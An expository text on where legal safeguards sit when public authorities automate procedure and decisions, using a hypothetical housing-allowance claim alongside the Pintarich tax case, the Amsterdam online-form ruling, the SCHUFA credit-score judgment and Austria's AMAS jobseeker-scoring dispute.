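# Where safeguards must sit when administrative procedure and decision-making are automated

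## Procedure and decision, and what changes when software enters

Administrative procedure is the rules public authorities follow when they handle individual cases, such as benefit claims, visa applications or tax assessments. In most countries these rules divide a case into two parts, preparation followed by decision. During preparation, the authority tells the person what is happening, gathers facts and listens to the person's side. Legislators and courts attached different safeguards to each part, assuming that officials would carry out both.

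Authorities now use software for both procedure and decision. Automated decision-making is the use of software to produce an official outcome, with or without a person taking part. Hofmann, Mir and Schneider, in *Digital Administration*, use the term just as broadly, for full or partial automation of any procedure that leads to a public act. The term covers a tax bill that no official has read as well as a refusal that an official signed after reading a computer's advice.

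### One application from filing to notification

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to tenants whose household income is below 2,400 euros a month. Its housing office may pay above that ceiling if refusing would cause hardship. Rosa Dekker, a hospital cleaner who earns 2,050 euros, applies in May and asks for payment backdated to January. The office registers her claim and asks the tax authority about her household. The reply lists a son at her address who earns 600 euros, which brings the household's income to 2,650 euros. The office writes to Dekker that it intends to refuse, encloses the tax data and gives her two weeks to respond. She sends back the lease on the flat her son moved into on 1 April. A case officer then drafts a proposal to pay from April and refuse January to March.

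Everything so far belongs to the procedural phase, in which an authority prepares a case. The query to the tax authority, the warning letter and the draft are preparatory acts, or steps towards a decision. A person usually cannot challenge a preparatory act in court separately from the final decision.

The head of the unit now reads the file. From April onwards the income is under the ceiling, so she has to pay; lawyers call this a bound decision. For the first three months she has discretion, which *The Administration and You* (2024), a Council of Europe handbook of administrative-law principles, defines as the power to choose the most appropriate of several lawful solutions. She finds no hardship, writes down why, signs the letter and has it sent to Dekker with instructions on how to appeal. This is the decision phase, in which the authority settles the person's legal position, gives reasons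 and notifies them of the result. The signed letter is the final act, which settles the matter and which Dekker can challenge in court.

If the office had not sent the warning letter, Dekker would have lost the allowance for the whole period because of a son who no longer lived with her.

### Why lawyers keep the two phases apart

Preparation constrains the decision that follows. The head of the unit should decide on the basis of the file, which Dekker has had a chance to dispute. If the case goes to court, the judge can compare the reasons in the letter with the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasoning on which the decision rests. Separating preparation from decision also keeps unfinished cases out of court. Complaints usually have to wait for the final decision because the office may still correct the mistake itself before then, as it did with the son.

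Italian scholars worked out much of the theory. Italy had no general statute on administrative procedure until 1990, so the concept came from academic writing. Pastori (2022) recounts in *The origins of law no 241 1990 and foreign models* that scholars from the 1930s onwards saw procedure as a sequence of preparatory acts leading to a final decision, and held that only the final decision affected the person concerned. A. M. Sandulli gave this view its classic form in a 1940 treatise, and according to D'Orsogna (2005) the Italian notion of procedure still rests on it. Sandulli divided procedure into separate acts, each a precondition of the final one.

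Benvenuti (1952), in *Funzione amministrativa, procedimento, processo*, instead treated procedure as the form that the administrative function takes while a legal power turns into a concrete act. The first view places the decision at the end of the procedure, whereas on Benvenuti's view, which software makes hard to avoid, the outcome takes shape as the file grows, so anyone who wants to influence it has to be involved early.

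The safeguards follow the same division. Under the Council of Europe handbook, an authority planning an adverse decision should inform the person in good time, disclose the facts, evidence and legal basis it means to rely on, and let the person respond, with a representative if need be. The decision itself should give clear factual and legal reasons and state the available remedies and their time limits. In most legal systems, a decision is valid without proper notification but has no legal effect on the person until the authority provides it.

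The legal terms for these protections vary by country. Lawyers in continental Europe speak of the right to be heard, access to the file and the duty to give reasons. American lawyers speak of due process, which guarantees notice, a chance to respond, an impartial decision-maker and reasons before the state acts against someone. In Britain, Canada and Australia, the usual terms are procedural fairness and natural justice. All these legal systems have judicial review, under various names, in which a court examines whether an administrative act is lawful.

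Some of the differences go beyond vocabulary. *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (Conticelli, 2026), which compares how national experts would resolve the same invented cases, notes that British law contains no absolute duty to give reasons. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini's closing chapter for the same project, adds that English courts, and to some extent American ones, let an authority supply reasons during the lawsuit. Italian and Spanish courts would still annul the original decision. Signature rules also differ. Austrian law requires an authorised person to approve a written decision, while Spanish law attributes an automated act to the authority even if no civil servant took part directly.

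Not every case requires all the safeguards. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis) notes that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights limits the right to a hearing to measures that would affect the person adversely. Jančát's (2025) survey of eleven EU countries, *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, reports that Austrian authorities may omit the reasons when they grant what the applicant asked for. An authority that automates only its approvals therefore faces far fewer legal obstacles than one that automates its refusals.

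### Five places where software can enter

Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, finds that algorithms could be used when a case is opened, while it is investigated, when it is decided, and even when the decision takes effect. Dekker's claim has five points at which an algorithm could be used.

The earliest is the intake form. An online form may only collect answers, or it may also check them and stop the claim. If Dekker has to enter the income of everyone registered at her address, and the form closes because that income exceeds 2,400 euros, the office never opens a file, she gets no warning letter and nobody sees the lease. Conticelli discusses a hypothetical of this kind, in which a restaurant owner applies for pandemic aid on a platform and is told that she does not qualify, with no reasons and no way to correct her entries.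 In a similar real case in Amsterdam, the authority at first denied that refusing pandemic support through a digital form was a decision, and the district court had to establish that the applicant could object and appeal. The Council of Europe handbook says officials should help an applicant who has used the wrong form and warns against automatic rejection on that ground, but officials cannot help if the form closes before the claim reaches them.

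Data matching, the automatic comparison of records held by different authorities, comes next. In Dekker's case, it would place her son in the household because the tax register still lists him at her address, even though he has moved out. Matching can also help people. The Council of Europe handbook mentions that authorities could use data they already hold to pay benefits to people who never filed a claim. But a matched record tends to reach the case officer as an established fact, and the officer may have no reason to doubt it.

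Software can also sort or score claims. A program might rank them by their likelihood of error or fraud, and send Dekker's to a slower queue because her household changed in the middle of the year. The score does not formally decide her claim, but it may still cost her months of rent. The Slovak Constitutional Court faced a related problem in 2021, when it examined software that the tax administration used to rate how risky businesses were. Jančát reports that the court found the practice unconstitutional because it lacked a legal basis, whether the rating led to a decision or to the authority doing nothing.

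Software can also draft a recommendation, or the reasons for one, to inform an official who formally makes the decision. This is what "decision support" usually means. In Conticelli's second hypothetical, a woman applies for a licence for a newspaper kiosk. An AI program weighs population density, traffic and her personal circumstances, and produces a negative opinion. The local authority has discretion to depart from the opinion but refuses the licence, giving no reasons beyond the opinion and a general reference to the public interest. As Conticelli reads the case, the opinion left the authority no real alternative. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, could explain a refusal like this. So could a heavy caseload, or a manager who asks for an explanation only when staff disagree with the program.

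At the last of the five places, the software makes the determination itself, applying the income ceiling and issuing the letter. Speed-camera fines work this way in many countries, and Austrian tax offices fully automate decisions on late payment. German law permits full automation only where the authority has no discretion and no assessment to make, according to Ferrari Zumbini. Under that rule, the city could automate Dekker's payments from April, but a person would have to consider hardship for the first three months.

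Primerano contrasts software used as a "cognitive tool", which organises information for an official, with software used as a "decisional code", whose output is the content of the decision. The contrast is useful, but which category a program falls into depends on how an office uses it. The same income calculation changes from a cognitive tool to a decisional code if staff don't check the household.

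### Rules, learned models and language models

The kind of software also matters, mainly because different kinds fail in different ways. A program built on fixed rules applies them as written, for example by refusing a claim if household income exceeds 2,400 euros. The same input always produces the same output, and someone who reads the code can trace how. But somebody had to define "household" for the program, and if the programmer chose "everyone registered at the address", that definition now governs every claim. Discretion can end up in code in the same way. A mistake in such a rule affects everyone in the same situation.

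A learned model derives its pattern from past cases. Its developers do not write down the premises, so officials cannot list them beforehand. Ferrari Zumbini describes this as a reversal of ordinary legal reasoning. An official normally reasons from the rule and the facts to a conclusion, but with a learned model the conclusion comes first and the authority has to reconstruct the grounds afterwards. Some errors show up only across many cases, for instance when the model flags foreign claimants far more often than others.

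Language models are learned models too, trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They can summarise a file, answer an applicant's questions or write a letter. Their particular risk for administrative law is that they can write a fluent, legally plausible justification for a refusal whether or not anybody refused on those grounds.

The law mostly treats these kinds of software alike. Conticelli found that almost none of the national reports tied the legal safeguards to the type of algorithm. That seems right for Dekker's entitlement to a hearing and to reasons, since she needs both whichever kind is used. Uniform treatment is less helpful to someone trying to find out where an error came in. Authorities also mix techniques in practice. Roehl studied semi-automated and fully automated systems in Danish tax, labour-market, agricultural, and business and social policy, and these often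 combined scripted office routines, rule-based models and statistical regression with government databases and citizen portals.

A single language model can now handle both phases. It could guide Dekker through the form, summarise the tax data and her lease, draft the warning letter, and write the proposal and the reasons for the head of the unit to sign. If the summary left out the date the lease began, the proposal and the reasons would leave it out too. The head of the unit would find that the reasons matched the summary, because both came from the same tool. Each phase used to serve as a check on the other, partly because different people worked on them from the original papers. To restore that check, the head of the unit would have to read the lease itself.

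### The decisive step

Whether the two phases are distinct in law and whether they are distinct in fact are separate questions, and the answers can differ.

The legal answer comes from statutes and judgments, and it is not always clear. One Czech provision follows the line between procedure and decision almost exactly. As Jančát describes it, authorities may exercise their powers through automated processing of personal data, except to issue decisions. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 lets public bodies use AI only to support a human decision-maker, who remains solely responsible. Elsewhere the law is unsettled. Ferrari Zumbini notes that lawyers still debate whether an automatic rejection is a final decision, open to immediate appeal, or an internal step that an official later adopts.

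Answering the factual question requires looking at how the office works. A city could comply fully with the Czech provision and have an official issue every decision, even though the data match determines the result weeks earlier. Whatever the law calls it, the decisive step is the one after which the outcome no longer changes in practice.

Austrian case law comes close to this idea. Jančát reports that since the 1980s the Constitutional Court has held that an authority must actually be able to exercise decisive influence on the computer-supported process behind a decision that the law attributes to it. This is a factual requirement, but Austrian courts apply it more formally. Without a special statute, they reject a purely automated decision but accept a computer-generated one if an authorised person approved its dispatch. The rule as stated does not distinguish between an official who reads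 the file before approving a letter and one who approves hundreds of letters without reading the files.

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people can check, correct or stop an automated system. Ferrari Zumbini groups these arrangements by timing: people may test and approve the software before it is used, monitor it while it runs, or review its output before the decision goes out. Meaningful human involvement is narrower and means participation by a person who has the information, authority and time to reach a different result. An authority can have oversight through audits and test reports without meaningful involvement in any particular case.

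Identifying the decisive step means asking after which steps the outcome could still change and who could change it. In one version of the housing office, the case officer sees the matched tax record, reads Dekker's lease and can correct the number of people in the household. The outcome stays open until the head of the unit signs, so the signature is the decisive step. In a second version, the officer's screen shows "household income 2,650 euros, not eligible" and has no field for a correction. Dekker gets the same warning letter and the same two weeks, but her lease goes into the file as an attachment, and the head of the unit signs the refusal because the system offers no other letter. Both offices follow the same steps on paper, but in the second the data match is decisive because the hearing that follows cannot change the outcome.

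Answering the test requires evidence of what officials saw on the screen in practice, how long they spent on a case, whether they could enter a different result, and how often they did. If officials depart from a recommendation in one case out of a hundred, they may be deferring to it blindly, or the recommendation may be right most of the time. Telling these apart requires knowing what happened in the cases where it was wrong. The outcome also remains open in the sense that Dekker can still win in court after the second office refuses her. But a court corrects the result only for people who bring a case, and she would first have to work out from the letter that the office had counted her son.

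## An Australian tax letter: when an automated output counts as a decision

A person who asks a court to set aside an official outcome normally has to point to a decision. Usually nobody disputes that one exists, because an official looked at a file and signed a letter. But Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, received a letter that a computer had assembled and no official had read. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia split two to one on whether sending the letter amounted to a decision about the interest on his tax debt.

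### The letter and the loan

Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for about 1.16 million Australian dollars, of which roughly 821,000 was tax and 335,000 interest for late payment. The commissioner of taxation may waive such interest, for example when special circumstances make a waiver fair and reasonable. Pintarich's accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the office passed the request to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart.

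Celantano and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if Pintarich paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked Celantano to put it in writing so that he could show it to the bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the office wanted the tax paid in full while it considered the interest.

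Celantano then keyed some data into one of the office's many template letters. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location under a deputy commissioner's name. In this letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January and described the sum as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano had not seen the text before it went out, and he could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got there. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him the money, and he paid on the due date.

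The office went on charging interest. In May 2015 it refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August a deputy commissioner told Pintarich that the office had issued the December letter in error. After another application, the office waived part of the interest in May 2016, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich challenged this last decision, arguing that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again to give him less.

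### A conclusion and its expression

All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that Pintarich's payment would clear both the tax and the interest on his account. The trial judge had thought the sum covered only the tax and the interest still to accrue before the payment date.

Both sides accepted that the office could waive interest only by deciding to. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, in the majority, held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion, so the meaning of the letter did not settle the case. Celantano, the only officer considering the request, had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but none about the interest. He even believed that he could not waive more than 75,000 dollars, although that limit came from an internal policy and his legal authority had no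 ceiling. The letter therefore expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Since the office had not decided on the waiver in 2014, it was free to do so in 2016.

The argument depends on the requirement of a mental process, which the majority took from a 1999 refugee case, *Semunigus*. A tribunal member had signed a refusal and handed it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments later the same day. Justice Finn had to determine whether they came too late. He described a decision as a conclusion reached through a mental process, followed by an overt act that makes it final. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion, so the dispute was only about the overt act. The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the description to tax interest.

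The majority accepted, however, that Finn's description may not suit every issue. They discussed a Western Australian case about two applications to hold polo tournaments on the same beach at the same time. By granting one application, the local council had also refused the other, even without considering the refusal. The majority added that a court would usually want evidence before finding that an official letter did not reflect a real conclusion. They conceded that the result might look unfair to Pintarich, but thought such a case was unlikely to arise often.

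Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that Finn had described what usually happens, but thought the description was fast becoming "an artefact of the past" because automated systems now produce outcomes without human thought. He thought a court should ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had authority to waive the interest, was handling the request, and had deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. Likewise, a court order is still a decision even if the judge meant to order something else. Kerr accepted that some documents do not even look like decisions, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher.

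Kerr also separated the existence of a decision from its validity. A purported decision looks like a decision but has a legal defect, and it often keeps its practical effect until someone asks a court to set it aside. The tax office could have argued that the waiver was legally defective, and it might have won, because Australian law sometimes lets an authority disregard its own invalid decision. Instead, it argued that there had been no decision.

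Kerr's view seems fairer to people who deal with a government by post. The majority's test turns on what an officer was thinking, which the agency can prove much more easily than a recipient who, like Pintarich, has only the letter. But if one faulty template produced thousands of generous letters, Kerr's view would require the agency to correct or overturn each of them through some legal procedure, and it might be unable to recover the money. A simpler safeguard would have been to show Celantano the finished letter before the system posted it.

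Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that the High Court refused to hear Pintarich's appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success. Senators then questioned the tax office, whose second commissioner promised steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

### A refusal that nobody considered

Celantano spoke to the taxpayer and started the process that produced the letter. Suppose instead that Rosa Dekker, the housing-allowance applicant, applies to an Australian agency whose program compares her household income with the ceiling and emails a refusal overnight. No officer sees her claim. If the majority's test applies as written, the agency has not made a decision, because there is an outward expression but no mental process.

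Without a decision, Dekker's claim is still pending, and she can challenge the failure to decide it under the main federal statute on judicial review, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, if an official has a duty to decide. A court could then order the agency to decide. But Dekker wants a ruling on whether her son belongs in the household calculation, and a court that finds the agency never refused her claim would not examine that question. Months of litigation would only get her a first decision from the agency.

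A court might also decline to apply the test to her. The majority was deciding whether an officer had used a power to waive interest, and said that earlier cases about which decisions are reviewable under the 1977 Act gave it little help. A later court could follow the polo case and find that the agency had refused Dekker without any mental engagement. She would still have to win that argument before anyone considered her income.

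Kerr's approach would get Dekker to the merits sooner. The agency sends such emails in the ordinary course of business, and anyone who read hers would take it for a refusal. His reasoning would have to be extended somewhat, because he relied on Celantano's personal authority and no officer acted in Dekker's case. But once a court treated the email as at least a purported decision, it could set it aside on the ground that no authorised person had made it. One disadvantage for Dekker is that the time limit for challenging the refusal would start when she received it.

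### Why courts wait for the final act

A person can also go to court too early, because Australian judges generally require a decision that is "final or operative and determinative, at least in the practical sense". The trial judge in *Pintarich* took this wording from the High Court.

The leading authority in EU law is *IBM v Commission* (case 60/81), which the Court of Justice decided in 1981. The European Commission had opened competition proceedings against IBM and sent it a statement of objections, which sets out the suspected infringements and invites the company to reply. IBM asked the court to annul both steps. The court refused, holding that a person can challenge a measure if it has binding legal effects that distinctly change their legal position. In a procedure with several stages, this is normally the final measure, which definitively lays down the authority's position. IBM could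 complain about defects in the earlier steps when it challenged the final decision. The court recognised an exception for a step that concludes a special procedure of its own, and left open how it would treat a measure without even the appearance of legality.

The United States has a similar rule in statute. Section 704 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, generally limits judicial review to "final agency action" and lets courts examine preliminary steps when they review the final action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

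Courts keep the rule partly to protect the administrative procedure. In *IBM* the judges did not want to rule on questions before the Commission had taken a position on them. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), an oil company tried to challenge a complaint that started proceedings against it. The US Supreme Court reasoned that early review would deny the agency a chance to correct itself and might prove unnecessary.

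These reasons assume that the authority can still change its mind. The Commission could drop an objection after reading IBM's reply. But the housing office cannot change its mind once the data match has run, because its screen has no field for a correction. Dekker has to wait for the refusal letter before she can sue. She can then challenge the match as a defect in the final decision, so the rule only delays her challenge. The delay costs her rent, and the court will have to examine more than the signed letter to find the error. If the software merely leaves her claim in a slow queue, there is no final act, and she has to challenge the agency's failure to decide.

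Each of these legal systems has ways around the rule, though none was designed for software. The words "at least in the practical sense" give Australian judges some room to look at how an office works. The 1977 Act also treats a report or recommendation as a decision if a statute requires it before the final decision. In *Bennett* itself, ranchers and irrigation districts could challenge a wildlife agency's opinion, formally only advice to another agency, because it changed what that other agency could lawfully do. A computer recommendation with that kind of legal force might also qualify, but one that officials follow only out of habit probably would not, even if they always follow it. EU data protection law is broader, since it can treat a score as a decision when someone else relies on it heavily.

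### The online form that blocked the applicant

An online form can decide a case before the authority considers that one exists. The Amsterdam dispute began in 2020, when a man tried to apply for COVID support. The form showed a message that his housing costs were too low to qualify, and he could not complete it. He took a screenshot and objected to the refusal. The authority answered that a screenshot was not a decision, so he had nothing to object to. This position had some logic, since a person who has not finished an application has not obviously made one.

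The District Court of Amsterdam rejected it in May 2022. The court reasoned that an email can be a decision, so a screenshot can be one too (Dutch contribution to Zußner and Wang 2026, *Case 1*). The message was meant to have a legal consequence because it denied the application, and it included the reason.

A Dutch expert described this experience at a research meeting in Rome in 2024, and according to Conticelli the researchers based their restaurant-owner hypothetical on it. In it, Mrs Ratatouille is claiming a 5,000-euro bonus when the platform blocks her. Her case differs from the Dutch one in two ways. She gets no reason, which makes her position worse. But when she asks the office, it tells her that the block amounts to a formal denial, which the Amsterdam authority had refused to concede.

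Experts on eleven legal systems answered the hypothetical in Zußner and Wang. They agreed that using an algorithm does not prevent review of the denial, but they reached that conclusion in different ways, and the remedies differ.

The German analysis is most detailed on whether the message is a decision. An administrative act in German law must make a binding determination, and the words "You are not eligible for the bonus" could merely inform the applicant. Under the German analysis, the message is an act because the office later treated the matter as closed. The applicant's question to the office would not count as an objection, so she would still have to file one where the law requires it. German courts do not require a hearing before an authority refuses a new benefit, reasoning that the refusal takes away nothing the applicant already had, but most legal scholars disagree. The missing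 reasons are a defect, but the authority can supply them as late as the court proceedings. If she meets the conditions, the court itself will award her the bonus.

In Austria the block would count as an official notification, and the administrative court would establish the facts and decide on the bonus. The Austrian answer does not cover who approved the notification. This could matter because the Austrian courts have a rule against purely automated decisions, and an authority might cite it against Mrs Ratatouille to argue, much as the Australian tax office did, that no decision exists.

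The rules for the EU's own institutions give her more procedural protection than German law does. If the Commission ran the platform, the block would breach her right to be heard and the Commission's duty to give reasons. It would also breach the ban on fully automated decisions in the data protection rules for EU bodies, unless EU law authorised it with suitable safeguards or she had explicitly consented. In France the denial would be void because the authority failed to state that it had relied on an algorithm. That would remove the refusal, but she still wouldn't know whether she qualified.

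The British author spends little time on whether a decision exists. He thinks a court would probably find the refusal unreasonable, since the authority invited her to apply and then rejected her arbitrarily, and that fairness would require reasons on these facts. In the United States, a formal and final denial brings the case within section 704, but she would also have to show a concrete injury. The American authors cite a 2021 case in which a man blamed a computer error at the tax agency for the denial of his COVID stimulus payment. The court dismissed his claim because the denial was not enough to establish an injury. The American authors are unsure whether that reasoning would apply to her.

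The Estonian author finds the scenario unlikely. Online services in Estonia must let applicants resume an interrupted application or start again, even if their own mistake caused the interruption. This would protect Mrs Ratatouille sooner than a right of appeal, because she could correct a wrong entry the same afternoon.

The German answer depends heavily on the office's admission that it had refused her. If the screen had read "You do not appear to meet the conditions" and the office had told her that it had no record of an application, she would still not have the money, but the argument that the authority had made a binding determination would be considerably weaker. The Amsterdam ruling helps such applicants to some extent, because the court looked at the message's effect on the application and not at how the authority described it. But it helps only people who know that they can object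 to a web page and think to save a copy. A form that lets applicants submit despite the warning would open a file for everyone else as well.

### Australian statutes that attribute outputs to officials

Legislators can avoid the *Pintarich* problem with a deeming provision, a rule that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is typical. It lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the department's control, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. In his dissent, Kerr cited another example, section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. Huggins cites a journalist's July 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies.

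Huggins uses the count to question the majority's belief that cases like Pintarich's would be rare. The count shows that automated decisions were common by then. But where a deeming provision applies, the person has a decision to challenge and nobody needs to look for a mental process. The gap is in systems that Parliament has not covered, including ordinary letter templates. Even a deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich. The template program printed a sentence that the officer had not intended, without assessing whether to waive Pintarich's interest, so a court could have held that neither the program nor the officer had decided the question.

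Deeming an output to be an official's decision also does not improve it. If a statute requires the official to be satisfied that a refusal is fair, deeming does not mean that anyone considered fairness. Some statutes deal separately with malfunctions. Under the Migration Act, for example, the minister can replace a computer-made visa decision with a more favourable one if the program was not working correctly. Unlike the tax office, the minister cannot use this power to withdraw a benefit.

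The Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026, a government bill introduced on 1 July (Australian Government Solicitor, 2026), does not appear to change what counts as a decision. In his speech *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, the opposition MP Wallace (2026) supported the bill and went through its main measures, which include wider powers for registrars of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders government decisions, as well as identity checks and spoken reasons in migration cases. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre (2026) opposed several of the measures in a submission also titled *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*. Neither the speech nor the submission mentions a new definition of "decision" in the 1977 Act.

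The bill would, however, affect how people challenge decisions. A tribunal member could announce a migration decision orally, and the 35-day limit for going to court would run from that announcement. The applicant would normally have 14 days to ask for written reasons, and the tribunal another 14 to provide them. An applicant who asks on the last day could be left with one week to read the reasons, find a lawyer and file. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre warns that some people would get the reasons too late, because regulations could allow the tribunal more time.

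In September 2026, after complaints about an algorithm that determined aged care funding, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill that deals with automation directly. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decision-making and would give people a fast right to review. For high-risk decisions, a person would have to oversee the system and be able to override it.

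## Austria's jobseeker scores: when preparation decides the outcome

In Pintarich's case, an Australian court found no decision behind a letter that looked like one. Under European data protection law, by contrast, a calculation can count as a decision even though an official decides the case afterwards. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Austrian authorities and courts argued for five years over whether Article 22 covered a program that estimated how likely unemployed people were to find work.

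### The score and the interview

Austria's public employment service started developing the program, known as AMAS (the German abbreviation for "labour market opportunities assistance system"), in 2016. The findings in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), list ten inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market, and how long the service had been handling the person's case. From these, AMAS calculated the probability that the person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used regression, a statistical method that estimates from past cases how much each input raises or lowers the result.

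The service used the probability to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the high group would mainly get help with quick placement, while the medium group could get every kind of support. The low group could still get 90 to 95 per cent of the measures, but not the expensive specialised training. The service meant to give the medium group the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report. Someone near the bottom of the medium group could therefore lose access to a training course because of a slightly lower score.

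Under an internal guideline, counsellors were to treat the score only as a starting point. They were to interview each jobseeker about their wishes, their career and the causes of their unemployment, and assess their prospects together with them. The counsellor then chose a support strategy. The counsellor also made the final decision on the jobseeker's group, but had to record any express disagreement from the jobseeker in the support agreement. The interview also had to cover motivation, addiction, debt and housing, which AMAS left out, and add detail on education, which AMAS recorded on a scale of only three levels.

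Suppose Rosa Dekker, the housing-allowance applicant, lived in Vienna and had lost her cleaning job. AMAS puts her in the low group. She tells her counsellor that she has finished half of a nursing course, which the three-level scale cannot show. If the counsellor then moves her to the medium group, the outcome was still open in the interview. But under the same guideline, a counsellor with only ten minutes might leave her in the low group, which would make the calculation the decisive step.

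### How a score became a decision

The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about consumer credit. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan because of her score asked SCHUFA about it. As Nathan Genicot recounts in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her the score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a business secret. SCHUFA does not lend money, so on an ordinary reading only the lender had made a decision. A German court asked whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

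On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR sets three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, partly because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. On the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

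The court then considered what would follow if the score were merely a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 although its number had practically settled the application. The customer would also have trouble getting an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA could reply that it had made no such decision, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court wanted to avoid this gap in protection. (The EU's later AI Act, by contrast, exempts some tools from its high-risk rules because they only perform a preparatory task.)

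With this reasoning, the court came close to looking for the decisive step. Four decades earlier, in *IBM*, it had made a company wait for the final act because the Commission could still change its mind. The banks in SCHUFA's case could also depart from the score, but they hardly ever did.

A score that counts as a decision is prohibited unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A public authority will usually need to rely on legislation.

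### Objections to the SCHUFA reasoning

Genicot welcomed the judgment but saw a practical difficulty, because the legal status of a score now depends on how its buyer uses it. A score is a decision if a bank applies a cut-off to it, but only information if the bank weighs it with other evidence. Yet a credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know who will use the score or how. One solution Genicot considers is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. An American statute already requires these agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

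The court's treatment of the word "solely" can also be criticised. If the second condition concerns how the score is produced, practically every computer-generated score meets it. Whether a human took a real part in the refusal then matters only in deciding whether the bank drew "strongly" on the score, a word that does not appear in Article 22. This protects people against a bank clerk who follows a score without question, but it leaves the threshold unclear. Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but the court did not say whether refusal in 70 per cent of them would be. German courts were still working on the question in July 2025, when the Munich Higher Regional Court issued an advisory order on when a credit score is an automated decision. The order is listed in the Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2025).

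It is also doubtful that reasoning about two companies applies to a program and a counsellor in the same authority. The information gap arises because SCHUFA knows the formula and the bank does not. An employment service has both the formula and the jobseeker's file, so it could explain the outcome whichever step counted as the decision. It can also tell its counsellors how to use a score, which SCHUFA cannot do with a bank, so it knows in advance what the score is for. This largely removes Genicot's difficulty within one authority.

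But the risk of evasion is greater inside one authority. If a counsellor's confirmation were enough to take a score outside Article 22, an authority could avoid the rule by adding a confirmation step to its own software. Because the right to an explanation depends on there being an automated decision, the jobseeker would then have no clear right to one, even though the service could easily explain the score. The Court of Justice was worried mainly about circumvention, so extending its reasoning to a single authority seems right, although the argument about missing information does not apply there.

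### From the ban to the Supreme Administrative Court

The Austrian dispute began well before the SCHUFA judgment. On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the employment service from using AMAS from 1 January 2021, when counsellors would have had to start using it, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority mainly objected that no statute provided for the scores. In its view, AMAS combined existing data into new information about a person, and the law had to mention this expressly. It also saw a breach of Article 22 because only internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors. The authority considered these guidelines non-binding and beyond outside review, and it could not rule out that some counsellors would rely on the score alone.

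The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and the guideline left the final decision to counsellors. The authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead counsellors to adopt the score routinely. The court replied that this concerned the service's duty to prevent misuse, which was not the subject of the case. On this view, a written instruction that counsellors make the final decision keeps a system outside Article 22, however they use the score in practice.

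VOL.AT dates the ban to 19 August, but the Supreme Administrative Court gives 16 August. PPC Land describes the ban as in effect from 1 January 2021, although the first annulment came two weeks earlier and stood for three years. The service could have made little use of the annulment. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it had already been forced to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros.

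The authority appealed. The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. The court rejected the authority's main objection. It held that the employment service statute did not have to mention profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, because it described the service's task clearly enough and listed the data the service could use.

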